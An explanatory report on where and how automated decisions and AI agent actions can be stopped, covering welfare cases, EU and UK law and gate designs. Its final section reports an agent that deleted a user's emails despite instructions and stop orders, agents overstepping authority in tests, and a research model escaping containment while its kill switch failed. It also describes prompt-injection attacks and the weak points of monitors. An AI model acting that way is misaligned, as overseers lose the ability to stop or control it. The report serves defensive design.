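# Action boundaries and independent stops in automated decision systems

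## What is an automated decision, and what are the ways to stop one?

An automated decision system is software that makes, or helps make, decisions that people would otherwise make themselves. Banks use them to accept or refuse loans, employers to shortlist applicants, and governments to check benefit claims. Some systems follow written rules, while others use statistical models trained on past cases. Companies have also begun to connect AI models to email, payment systems and command lines, so the software that chooses an action can also carry it out.

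All of these systems make mistakes, so it matters who can stop a mistaken decision, and how late. Everyday descriptions often leave this unclear. "The algorithm cut off her benefits" may describe a case in which a program produced a number, a clerk read it, and a payment system carried out the clerk's instruction. A stop could have come at any of those points, and each would have been a different kind of stop.

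### Scores, recommendations, decisions and actions

A score is a number or category that a system attaches to a case. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, describes a score that the department uses. New claimants of Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit, can ask for an advance before their first regular payment, and the model outputs the probability that a request is fraudulent. That probability does not by itself determine whether the advance is paid or refused.

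A recommendation attaches a course of action to a case, such as reviewing a claim or suspending it. Often a threshold turns a score into a recommendation. In the DWP model, according to Counsel, a magazine for barristers, requests that score above the threshold go to staff for review. A decision settles what the organisation will do. For these requests, a DWP employee decides whether to approve or decline the advance. An action puts the decision into effect, in this case by paying the advance or withholding it. An action is consequential if it changes someone's rights, money, safety, data or property, or the state of a system others rely on.

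Someone who sees "high risk" on a screen may simply agree with it, even when other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. The DWP tries to prevent it by giving employees a mix of high-risk requests and a control group, without showing them the risk rating or whether the model picked the case. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy regulator, considers a process in effect automated when a reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, whatever the organisation chart shows (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025).

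Decisions can be automated to different degrees. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages, each of which can be automated to a different extent: taking in information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Governments also define automated decisions differently. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a decision is partially automated even if the system only gives an officer a score or a summary. The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as "solely" automated only if no person was meaningfully involved in it.

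### Agents and tool calls

In this report, an agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as email, a payment system or a command line. The UK's data protection regulator defines an AI agent more broadly, according to a summary by the trade body techUK, as software that can carry out processes or tasks with varying levels of sophistication and automation. That definition would include a lot of ordinary software.

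A developer gives the model a list of available operations and the form each request must take. To make a tool call, the model writes structured text that names one operation and fills in the details, for instance "suspend payment" with a claim number. Separate code reads the request, runs the operation and returns the result to the model, which then continues its task. The model "never runs anything on its own", as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it. The code that runs the operation may belong to the deployer, the organisation using the system, or to the provider, the organisation supplying it.

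Ordinary software always sits between an agent's request and any effect, and that software can refuse the request. The action boundary is the last point at which a refusal still works. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), a proposed technical standard for high-risk AI actions, defines an "execution boundary" in nearly the same way, but adds that whether every route to the effect passes through that point depends on how the deployer has set things up. For example, a check on the payment tool is of little use if the agent can also reach the payment database from a command line.

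### A running example

Suppose a welfare agency pays a weekly benefit and wants to find claims it is overpaying. Its process has five stages.

1. **Score.** A model reads the agency's records and gives each claim a number for how likely an overpayment is.
2. **Recommendation.** Claims above a threshold go onto a list, each with the proposal to suspend.
3. **Suspension.** A caseworker suspends the payment. In a variant of the example an agent does so, by a tool call to the payment system.
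4. **Recovery.** The agency concludes that it overpaid the claimant, records a debt and starts to collect it, perhaps out of later payments.
5. **Appeal.** The claimant asks for a review, and the reviewer confirms the decision or reverses it.

The first consequential action happens at stage 3, and its action boundary is just before the payment system accepts the suspension. Stage 4 has its own action boundary because an agency can suspend a claim without creating a debt. In this example, a harmful action means suspending the claim of someone who was entitled to the money, or pursuing them for a debt.

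A similar case occurred in Britain in 2025, when HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, which also pays Child Benefit, looked for claimants who had moved abroad. It used a data match rather than a score. The Home Office compared claimants' names with airline passenger records and returned those who seemed to have left. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, reports that HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries between August and October, suspending each payment at once and sending a letter asking for proof of residence. Claimants who did not answer within a month lost the benefit. Those who disagreed could ask for a "mandatory reconsideration" and then appeal.

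The travel records had known gaps. They included people who had booked a flight and cancelled, and missed people who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home across the land border. In a letter to Parliament, HMRC's chief executive said that by late July 2026 it had confirmed about 14,400 of the claimants as eligible and about 9,300 as ineligible (Marks, 2026). Roughly three in five of the people whose payments stopped had been entitled to them. HMRC told the auditors that it had used no automated decision-making and that its staff had suspended each payment by hand.

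### Five ways to stop an action

The five main ways of stopping or undoing an action differ in when they act and who uses them.

| | When it acts | Who uses it | In the welfare example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gate** | Before the action, which waits until the gate allows it | A person, a fixed rule or a separate program | The payment system holds every suspension until a second caseworker approves it |
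| **Interrupt** | While an action or process is running | An operator, a manager or an automatic monitor | A manager halts a batch of suspensions halfway through |
| **Override** | After the system's output, usually before the action | The person responsible for the case | A caseworker reads "suspend" and keeps paying |
| **Rollback** | After the effect | The organisation that acted | The agency restarts the payment and pays the arrears |
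| **Appeal** | After the decision | The person affected | The claimant asks for a review of the suspension or the debt |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a gate between an agent and all of its tools. The gate checks the value of the proposed action, whether it is reversible, and whether the instruction came from the agent's user or from a document the agent had retrieved. It can then allow the action, refuse it, or, if the action is lawful but consequential, send it to a person for review. An agent may therefore be allowed to read a bank balance but not to move the money.

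In both an override and an interrupt, a person contradicts the machine, but an override replaces one output in one case, while an interrupt stops the system. If the fault lies in the data or the threshold, a caseworker can keep overriding outputs while colleagues carry out the same mistake in other cases. For such faults, the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends a "stop-the-line" authority, similar to that used in factories, which lets an operator who suspects a systemic fault halt the entire system without risk of reprisal.

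At the end of October 2025, HMRC stopped opening new enquiries. This was an interrupt, and it did not help people whose payments had already stopped, who needed a rollback. HMRC checked the open cases for evidence of UK employment, and by mid-November it had automatically reinstated 5,327 payments. It also backdated the money owed to claimants it confirmed as eligible. A rollback of this sort repays the money but cannot undo the weeks a family spent without it. By April 2026, HMRC had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation.

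An appeal is the only one of the five that the affected person can start, and if it succeeds, it normally leads to a rollback. But the person must know about the decision and have the time and documents to contest it. HMRC's second attempt, from March 2026, was less demanding for claimants because it gave them a month to prove their eligibility before any suspension. HMRC had always requested evidence, but now it did so before the action boundary.

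Any of the first four can depend on the system it is supposed to halt. A stop is independent if it works without relying on that system.

### In the loop and on the loop

Two phrases common in debates over autonomous weapons describe a person's role in an automated decision. With a human *in* the loop, a person operates a gate, and nothing happens until that person acts. With a human *on* the loop, the system proceeds by itself while a person watches and can use an interrupt to intervene.

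The difference matters when the person does nothing, whether from illness, overwork or inattention. In the welfare example, if the caseworker goes home early, claimants keep their money for another day when the caseworker is in the loop but lose it when the caseworker is on the loop.

A process can require human review before some outcomes and not others. The DWP promises in its record that "there is always a human intervention and decision" for the requests its model refers, but it also mentions advances that are approved automatically. Human review is therefore required before a refusal but not always before a payment. That seems sensible if the worry is harm to claimants, and the delay it causes is modest. Legitimate requests that the model flags take a median of one day longer to pay than the automatic ones.

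Neither phrase describes how carefully the person reviews a decision. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that matched tax data against welfare records between 2016 and 2019, staff were formally responsible for validating the debt notices, so every notice officially had a human in the loop. The EDPS notes that many staff processed the notices without proper review because management set volume targets.

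### Miss rate and false-stop rate

Measuring how well a gate or a reviewer works takes two numbers. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that the check lets through. The false-stop rate is the share of acceptable actions that it blocks. These rates have different denominators, and a single accuracy figure hides both.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 proposed suspensions are subject to three different checks before they can take effect. Twenty of the suspensions are harmful because the claimant is entitled to the money.

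| Check | Harmful actions stopped (of 20) | Acceptable actions blocked (of 980) | Miss rate | False-stop rate | Correct verdicts (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 980 (98%) |
| Selective | 15 | 49 | 25% | 5% | 946 (94.6%) |
| Blocks everything | 20 | 980 | 0% | 100% | 20 (2%) |

The first check is a rubber stamp. It has never stopped anything, and it is right 98% of the time, simply because 98% of what comes before it is fine. The selective check prevents three quarters of the harm and scores worse. The arithmetic behind this is short. With 2% of actions harmful,

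accuracy = 1 − (0.02 × miss rate) − (0.98 × false-stop rate).

If 2% of decisions are harmful, cutting the miss rate from 100% to zero raises accuracy by at most two percentage points, and a false-stop rate of just over 2% cancels that gain. Accuracy depends less on catching harm as harm becomes rarer.

Even when a check has a low false-stop rate, most of the cases its reviewers see can be false stops. The selective check halts 64 suspensions, 49 of which were acceptable, so a reviewer will find nothing wrong in about three out of four held cases. This can lead to approval fatigue, the tendency to approve requests without reading them after many have been harmless.

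These are the check's error rates, which are easy to confuse with those of the scoring model at stage 1. When the model wrongly flags an entitled claimant and the check lets the suspension proceed, the model has produced a false alarm and the check has produced a miss. HMRC's three-in-five figure is the share of completed suspensions that turned out to be wrong, which is neither the model's error rate nor the check's. It leaves out everyone whose suspension a check had already stopped.

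HMRC's 2024 pilot allows a rough estimate of a real gate's miss rate, the share of wrongful suspensions it fails to prevent. Before suspending anyone, experienced staff searched payroll tax records for signs that the claimant still had a job in the UK, and dropped the case if they found any. By the National Audit Office's analysis, of every 100 matches investigated, 54 proved ineligible, 33 proved eligible, and 13 were dropped after the payroll check. If all 13 were entitled, the check prevented 13 of 46 wrongful suspensions and missed the other 33, a miss rate of about 72%. If some were not entitled, the miss rate was higher.

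The check against payroll records lets some errors through, partly because those records do not cover the self-employed, but it was still worth having. HMRC moved it to the end of the process for the 2025 rollout, on the grounds that temporary staff could not apply it. The 5,327 payments reinstated that autumn are a fair measure of how much the move harmed claimants.

The payroll check's false-stop rate is unknown. HMRC kept paying the people the check released and opened no enquiry into them, so it never learned how many had in fact moved abroad. To find out, HMRC would have to investigate a random sample of the released cases, much as the DWP sends its staff a control group alongside the requests its model flags.

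## When does a model's output become a consequential action?

The estimate that HMRC's payroll check missed about 72% of wrongful suspensions counts a suspended payment as the action. If only permanent loss of the benefit counted, the check would have missed none, because HMRC eventually confirmed those claimants as eligible. An organisation has to decide which step is the action before it can measure a check or choose where to put one. Engineers and lawyers have each worked out an answer, but they often disagree about the same case.

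### The engineering definition

The action boundary is the last point at which a person or a program can still refuse a proposed action before it has an effect outside the system. *From Intent to Execution Grant*, a proposed standard released in September 2026, defines it the same way. Mengting Wu and three colleagues wrote the standard, and all four work for a security vendor, Chengdu Havenlon Security Technology, so they have a commercial interest in convincing companies that agents need a checkpoint there. The idea is older than their paper. Computer scientists have long used "reference monitor" for a component that checks every request for access and that the requesting programs cannot tamper with.

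The word "last" matters because proposals can change before they become actions. An agent may turn a request into a goal, the goal into a plan, and the plan into a tool call with an amount and a recipient. A manager who approves the plan "pay the supplier" has not seen the account number. Wu and colleagues therefore apply the check to the final operation, with every detail filled in. They add that circumstances can also change, for instance if the evidence behind an approval expires before the payment goes out. A check on the plan may catch many mistakes, but it is not at the action boundary if the plan can still change afterwards.

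A check must also be able to block the action. A program that logs each payment as it leaves the bank runs at the right point but cannot stop the payment. Alerting a manager who cannot halt the transfer does not stop it either.

The hardest part of the definition to apply is "outside the system", because it depends on where one draws the system's edge. When the welfare agency's model writes a score into the agency's own case file, nothing has left the system. If the agency sends that score to a bank, the agency no longer controls the score. A single process can therefore have several action boundaries, one for each effect. Wu and colleagues limit their definition to the kinds of action, and the routes to them, that the deployer has declared in advance. This makes the definition workable but leaves any undeclared action without a boundary.

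Refusals are a further difficulty because they may require no action. To pay out a loan, a bank's software must send an instruction to the payment system, and a gate can hold that instruction. When the software refuses a loan, there is no payment instruction to hold, so the bank has to put its check on another event that represents the refusal, such as closing the application or sending the letter. Many automated decisions about people are refusals like this, and the law on automated decisions covers them directly.

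### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". The right applies only if there is a decision, it is solely automated, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them to a similar degree.

The GDPR does not define "decision". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reads the word broadly, partly because recital 71 in the law's preamble says that a decision "may include a measure". The recital's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention.

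Organisations argue most about the element "solely". According to Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026), the EU's data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review". A decision is therefore still solely automated if an official approves every score without reading it.

A legal effect is a change in someone's rights or contractual status, such as the refusal of a social benefit. "Similarly significant" effects are harder to define. Going by the recital, being turned down for credit or a job qualifies, even though nobody has a legal right to either.

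Although Article 22(1) is worded as a right, the CJEU treats it as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Safeguards then apply, including a right to contest the decision.

Whether Article 22 applies depends on how the organisation reached its decision and how much the decision matters to the person. The article does not mention a point at which someone could still stop the decision. The legal decision and the action boundary are usually close together when one organisation calculates the score, decides and acts, but they can be far apart when one company supplies the score and another acts on it.

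### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells information on people's creditworthiness. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

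OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU ruled that it is one if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it.

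The Court held that the concept of a decision was broad enough to include the result of a credit calculation, and this calculation was automated. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score leads banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. SCHUFA was therefore making a decision about OQ when it established her score, before any lender had acted.

The Court applied the word "solely" to SCHUFA's calculation, in which no person took part, and did not ask whether a loan officer had looked at the result. On this reasoning, a bank cannot take SCHUFA's score out of Article 22 just by having an employee sign each refusal. A loan officer's involvement would matter only if the officer departed from the score often enough that the bank no longer drew strongly on it.

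The Court also argued that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection. If the score were only preparation and the lender's refusal were the decision, OQ could not demand an explanation of the logic from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything. She could ask the lender, but a lender generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. Companies could escape much of Article 22 by dividing the work between them. This seems a good reason for the ruling, and it would apply to a welfare agency that bought its risk scores from a contractor.

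The weakness is that the result depends on how banks behave. The CJEU accepted the Wiesbaden court's finding because, in this kind of case, it interprets the law and leaves the facts to the national court. In *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Nathan Genicot points out that the same score could be a decision when one bank uses it as its only criterion but not when another weighs it among other factors. Yet SCHUFA has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it cannot know how every buyer will use the score. Genicot suggests treating all credit scores as decisions, and mentions a US law that makes credit agencies disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, however the scores are later used.

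Engineers have a milder version of this problem. A score that nobody reads has no effect, but the same score can stop someone's income if it is connected to a payment system. Engineers can inspect that connection before anyone switches it on, whereas loan officers' habits show up only in the record of past cases.

The judgment also makes SCHUFA answerable for a loan refusal that it cannot stop. SCHUFA can correct a score or decline to send it, but once the bank has the score, only the bank can still prevent the refusal.

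### Britain's replacement for Article 22

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but on 5 February 2026 Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 in British law. Organisations may now make significant decisions solely by automated means if they provide safeguards. Article 22B keeps tighter limits on decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted on the law firm blog Inside Privacy.

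Article 22A contains the British test of "meaningful human involvement", and the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives the regulator's interpretation. The reviewer must be able to influence the outcome, have the authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take into account the data behind the decision. This applies to every decision about a person, so spot checks are not enough, because they leave some cases unchecked. Designing the system does not count either, because the designers finish their work long before anyone's case comes up.

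The ICO also says that human involvement must come before the organisation applies the decision to the person, while the decision can still be changed. This is very close to the engineering definition, and it means that even a thorough review after the action boundary cannot make a decision less automated.

HMRC's suspensions in 2025 are a doubtful case on this test. Staff suspended each payment by hand, but without first making the payroll check, which might have changed their minds. An employee who has the authority to say no but lacks the relevant evidence seems to meet only part of the ICO's list.

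HMRC might argue instead that its system never took a decision. The ICO defines a decision as a conclusion reached after some analysis that may influence actions or engage someone's rights, and it excludes simple rules that people have set in advance. If a shop accepts only certain payment cards, the machine that rejects the others is applying the shop's decision. But a lettings platform that assesses would-be tenants on their rental history and payment behaviour takes its own decision. "Suspend anyone whose travel record shows no return" falls between these examples. It is a fixed rule, but applying it means drawing a conclusion about a person's life from incomplete personal data, and I expect most claimants would see it as a judgement about them.

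The guidance is still a draft. The ICO published it on 31 March 2026 and consulted on it until 29 May. On 13 November, the ICO's advertising report, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO also invited evidence on AI agents until 20 November for a statutory code on AI and automated decisions (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). Article 22A is law, but the tests for applying it could still change.

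### What the EU may change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. The Commission wanted, among other changes, to move away from reading Article 22 as a prohibition. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that member states had dropped this change from their first compromise text by March 2026. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, had campaigned against the proposal and still wants the whole package rejected.

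A narrower loosening remained in April. A note accompanying the next compromise, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), described a text that keeps the prohibition and its limited exceptions but relaxes the exception for contracts. A lender relying on that exception would not have to show that only a machine could make the decision. This would resolve a difficulty for lenders, because a clerk can nearly always assess a loan given enough time. It would also mean that the word "necessary" excludes fewer automated decisions.

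The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament had not adopted one by 25 October (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). Until the two agree on a text, the existing Article 22 applies.

The EU's AI Act, a separate law, draws a different line by attaching extra duties to "high-risk" systems, including many that organisations use in recruitment, credit and welfare. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, classifies systems mainly by the purpose the provider intends for them. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the draft, a person's involvement cannot change that purpose, so it does not affect the classification. Human oversight is instead one of the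 duties that apply once a system is classified as high-risk.

A lender that gives its staff real discretion over each application can therefore keep its own decisions outside Article 22 of the GDPR. Its scoring system is still high-risk under the Commission's reading of the AI Act, whatever the staff do.

The AI Act classifies systems by intended purpose, which a provider knows before selling a system, so it avoids Genicot's difficulty. The draft also closes the gap that worried the CJEU, because the Commission would assess AI systems that jointly influence a decision about someone as one system. The same would apply to agents that coordinate linked actions. But classification by purpose cannot show which of a system's outputs anyone acted on, so it doesn't help decide where to place a stop.

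The draft is not binding. The Commission consulted on it until 23 July, according to DLA Piper (2026), and the duties for systems used in areas such as recruitment and credit will apply only from 2 December 2027.

### A ranking that hides most applicants

Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a job, and software ranks them and shows a recruiter the top 100. The recruiter considers those 100 carefully and decides about them, but nobody has decided about the other 900. No program has sent those 900 a rejection, so an engineer who monitors only outgoing messages will not notice that anything has happened.

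If the recruiter never looks further down the list, the action boundary for the 900 is just before the software applies the cut-off. After that, nobody will consider them again. The employer may send the rejection letters weeks later, but holding them back would not change the outcome for anyone unless somebody also reopened the applications.

The law leads to a similar result. The ICO wants meaningful human involvement in every decision about a person, and carefully reading the top 100 applications doesn't provide that for the applicant ranked 101st. Under the SCHUFA reasoning, the ranking plays a determining role for every applicant it hides. The case is harder when the recruiter can scroll down to the rest. Whether the ranking then decides anything depends on how often recruiters scroll, which the employer can find out only by measuring it.

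Employers seem to underestimate how often a model's output becomes the decision. The ICO engaged with more than 30 of them between March 2025 and January 2026, and many described their recruitment tools as support for human decisions. According to Inside Privacy, the regulator's evidence suggested that often no person was meaningfully involved. The employers took part voluntarily, so they may not be typical, though volunteers are probably more careful than most.

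### A recommendation that takes effect unless someone objects

Suppose the welfare agency's system gives a caseworker a list of 200 proposed suspensions on Monday. The caseworker has time to examine 40 of them before Friday evening, when the system carries out every suspension the caseworker has not objected to.

The action boundary for all 200 decisions is Friday evening, because an objection would have worked until then. Legally, if the caseworker properly examined only 40 cases, those decisions had meaningful human involvement and the other 160 were solely automated, even though the caseworker could have stopped any of them.

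An agency might find it hard to tell afterwards which suspensions a caseworker had reviewed. If the caseworker examines a case and agrees with the suspension, the system records no objection, just as it does when the caseworker never opens the case. The ICO advises organisations to record how a person was involved, and in a process like this one an agency probably has no other way to defend itself.

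Letting the claimant object does not solve the problem. The ICO gives the example of a bank that sets credit limits automatically and has an employee look at a case only if the customer challenges the result. It concludes that the decision lacks meaningful human involvement. The customer's challenge is an appeal made after the bank has applied the decision.

### A fraud flag that only delays a payment

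When the DWP's model flags a request for an advance, the flag automatically delays the request, without anyone deciding that it should. An employee later decides whether to pay, but the claimant is already waiting when the employee first opens the case.

For an engineer, the delay is itself an effect. The claimant has less money today than they would otherwise have had, so the delay has its own action boundary, just before the flag diverts the request. Any gate that holds a payment during a check affects the person waiting for it.

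The legal question is whether the delay is significant. Most people could manage the median delay of one extra day, but someone who has asked for an advance because they cannot buy food might not. The ICO accepts that the same decision can be significant for some people and trivial for others, and says that freezing a bank account over suspected fraud can be significant. Unless an organisation can confidently tell the two groups apart, it should apply the safeguards to everyone.

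The length of the delay is also unknown at the start. A median of one day means that half the legitimate requests take longer. HMRC's suspensions were also formally temporary, but they left some entitled families without Child Benefit for weeks. An organisation could set a time limit, after which the payment goes out unless an employee has found a reason to stop it.

If the DWP picks the claimants in its control group at random, it has not evaluated anything about them, and under the ICO's definition it has probably not taken a decision about them. They may still wait as long for their money as the claimants the model flagged.

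### A draft email and a sent one

An agent that drafts an email changes nothing outside its user's mailbox, and the user can delete the draft. Once the mail server has passed the message on, the user cannot reliably get it back, so the action boundary is just before the server accepts it. This boundary depends on the set-up, however. If another program automatically sends everything in the drafts folder, a draft will go out unless the user deletes it. If the recipient can read the folder, saving the draft already discloses its contents.

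The legal answer depends on the email's purpose. If it tells a job applicant that they were unsuccessful, the employer had already made the decision, and an employee who clicks "send" on fifty such emails without opening the applications adds no meaningful involvement. The employee controls the action boundary and could stop any of the emails, but has no basis for choosing which to stop.

Suppose instead that the agent sends the customer database to a stranger. This could do far more harm than one wrong rejection, yet Article 22 would not normally apply, because nobody has made a decision about any of the customers. Other parts of the GDPR would apply. If an agent deletes a company's server or pays a fraudulent invoice, there may be no decision about a person at all, and the rules on automated decisions don't help in choosing where to put a stop.

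For those actions, the company does not need a person at the boundary. A fixed rule that blocks any payment above £10,000 to a new account can be a good gate, and fatigue does not affect it as it would a human reviewer. The same rule applied to benefit payments might prevent some expensive errors, but it would not count as human involvement in anyone's case.

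## Where in the process can a stop be placed?

A rule that blocks large payments to new accounts works because the payment software enforces it. People who use AI agents often write such rules into the agent's instructions instead, and the agent may not follow them.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to look through her personal email. According to Tom's Hardware, she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting messages anyway, and continued after she twice ordered it to stop. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). She ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and killed its processes. *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in the OECD's register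 of AI incidents, puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

The same set-up had worked for weeks on a test inbox. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so agent software condenses older material during long tasks. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) suggests that the software lost Yue's rule when it condensed her real inbox, which was much larger. The agent later told her that it remembered the rule and had violated it, but a model's later explanation is weak evidence of the cause.

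Yue's rule and her two orders to stop were text for the model to read, so they could work only if the model's next output complied with them. Killing the processes worked regardless of what the model would have written next, because it ended the program that passed tool calls to the mail account. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) takes the incident as evidence that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced limit.

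SmarterArticles cites an October 2026 study from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of test runs, so this was not an isolated event. Instructions are still worth giving because they reduce the number of bad proposals, but a check outside the model has to catch the rest.

### Limits set in advance

The earliest point to place a stop is before the task begins. A user can withhold a permission, cap spending or limit the agent to a list of tools. If Yue had given OpenClaw read-only access, the mail server would have rejected every deletion. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company applies the same idea to its research models by running them in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments.

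Such limits work without anyone watching them, but they can block useful actions and allow harmful ones. An agent that cannot delete anything cannot tidy an inbox, and a payment cap of £1,000 a day still allows up to £1,000 of fraudulent payments daily.

These rules are also hard for ordinary users to write. Yan had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them during the task. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who decided on each action individually. Of the 148 overreaching actions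 that went ahead in this group, 15 ran under an "allow" rule, and the participants approved the other 133 themselves.

Choosing "ask" was understandable because three of the categories contained both actions the task required and actions that overreached, and "never" would have blocked both kinds. Private information was the only category where "never" would not have blocked a required action, since both actions in it overreached.

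Rules about categories also require software that can identify each tool's category. In a separate test, Yan's classifier used each tool's name, description and input format, and its labels for the main type of action matched those of human annotators for 90% of 100 unseen tools. But it did not use the details of individual calls, so if one tool could delete either a single draft or a whole archive, the classifier would treat both actions the same.

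### A gate at the action boundary

A gate can use those details to let an agent email a colleague but block it from emailing a stranger.

*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tests a gate of this kind against 91 attacks that use a document, web page or downloaded script to steer an agent into misusing its access. Before each action, the gate checks whether the user's task or a trusted policy justifies it. A suggestion in a file the agent has read does not count as justification. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, the number of successful attacks fell from 33 (36.3%) to five (5.5%). On a second set of tasks, with a different model, putting the policy into the prompt without enforcing it in code helped only modestly.

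A gate blocks some legitimate work. Agents using the smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, completed 76% of the harmless tasks in the second set under AIRGuard, compared with 52% and 42% under two rival defences. A gate can also miss harm spread over several steps that each look harmless. AIRGuard therefore records earlier actions and becomes stricter when, for example, an agent reads a password and then tries to contact an outside server.

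All of this assumes that actions have to pass through the gate. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, argues that most existing controls don't ensure this. Fatmi's company sells the system the paper proposes, and the argument favours that system, but the comparison is useful.

| Where the check sits | What it can do | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Logging only | Record an action's effects | It cannot refuse anything |
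| Inside each tool | Refuse an action, if the tool's developer wrote a check | Protection varies from tool to tool |
| In the protocol, the agreed format for messages between agents and tools | Reject badly formed requests | A harmful request in the correct format passes |
| At a mandatory boundary | Refuse any action that lacks authorisation | It does not judge whether the agent's aim was sensible |

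Faramesh first rewrites each proposed action in a standard form, so that two versions of the same request look identical. It then compares the action with the organisation's policy and the current state of the system, and allows it, denies it or defers it to a person. If it allows the action, it issues a signed permit that works only for that exact action. The program that runs the tools rejects any action without a permit, so an agent can't avoid the check by calling a tool directly. If the check itself fails or times out, the action does not run.

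An automatic gate like this adds little delay. In Fatmi's tests on a single computer, the median decision took 2.24 milliseconds, and 95% took less than 10. None of 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly succeeded. Yet Fatmi also reports "coverage" of 0.9993 in normal operation, which by the paper's own definition means that seven in every 10,000 attempts ran without a valid permit. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test software introduced deliberately. That may be right, but it is hard to reconcile with calling the boundary "non-bypassable". At 20 actions a second, the same rate would allow about 50 unauthorised actions an hour.

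Fatmi is also a little too dismissive of protocols. Yan built a working gate on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, by placing a program between the agent and the tool server. The program could refuse harmful calls that the protocol's own format checks would have allowed. It can only stop calls that pass through it.

Many monitoring products sit beside the route and read a copy of each action. The original goes to the tool without waiting for the monitor's result, so even a fast and accurate monitor of this kind can only report what it finds. To prevent the action, the monitor would have to hold the original.

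OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers building on its models, shows how easily customers could confuse the two. For some types of request, OpenAI's system can recognise the next step of a suspicious conversation and block it. For others, it can only alert the developer's software through a webhook, an automatic message from one program to another. It doesn't cover a third type. The guide warns that "configuring an alert webhook does not enable automatic stopping". Even for the first type, the system is an interrupt, because it blocks what comes next.

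### An interrupt during execution

An interrupt can prevent only the actions that have not happened yet. If an agent works at a steady rate,

actions completed before a halt = rate × (time to notice + time to decide + time to take effect).

Suppose an agent performs 20 actions a second. A monitor takes 60 seconds to notice a problem, an operator takes 30 seconds to decide, and the halt takes 35 seconds to work. The agent completes 2,500 actions in those 125 seconds. An instantaneous halt would still allow 1,800, so in this example the organisation would gain more from noticing the problem sooner.

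Some agents work much faster. ClawBeat's *'I broke something'* (2026), summarising a TechRadar report, describes a coding agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. An operator who needed 125 seconds to stop it would have been too late. A limit on tool calls per second might not have helped either, because one command can delete an entire folder and the agent may have made only a few calls.

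The formula also assumes that the halt works. In September 2026 one of OpenAI's research models escaped its restricted environment and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

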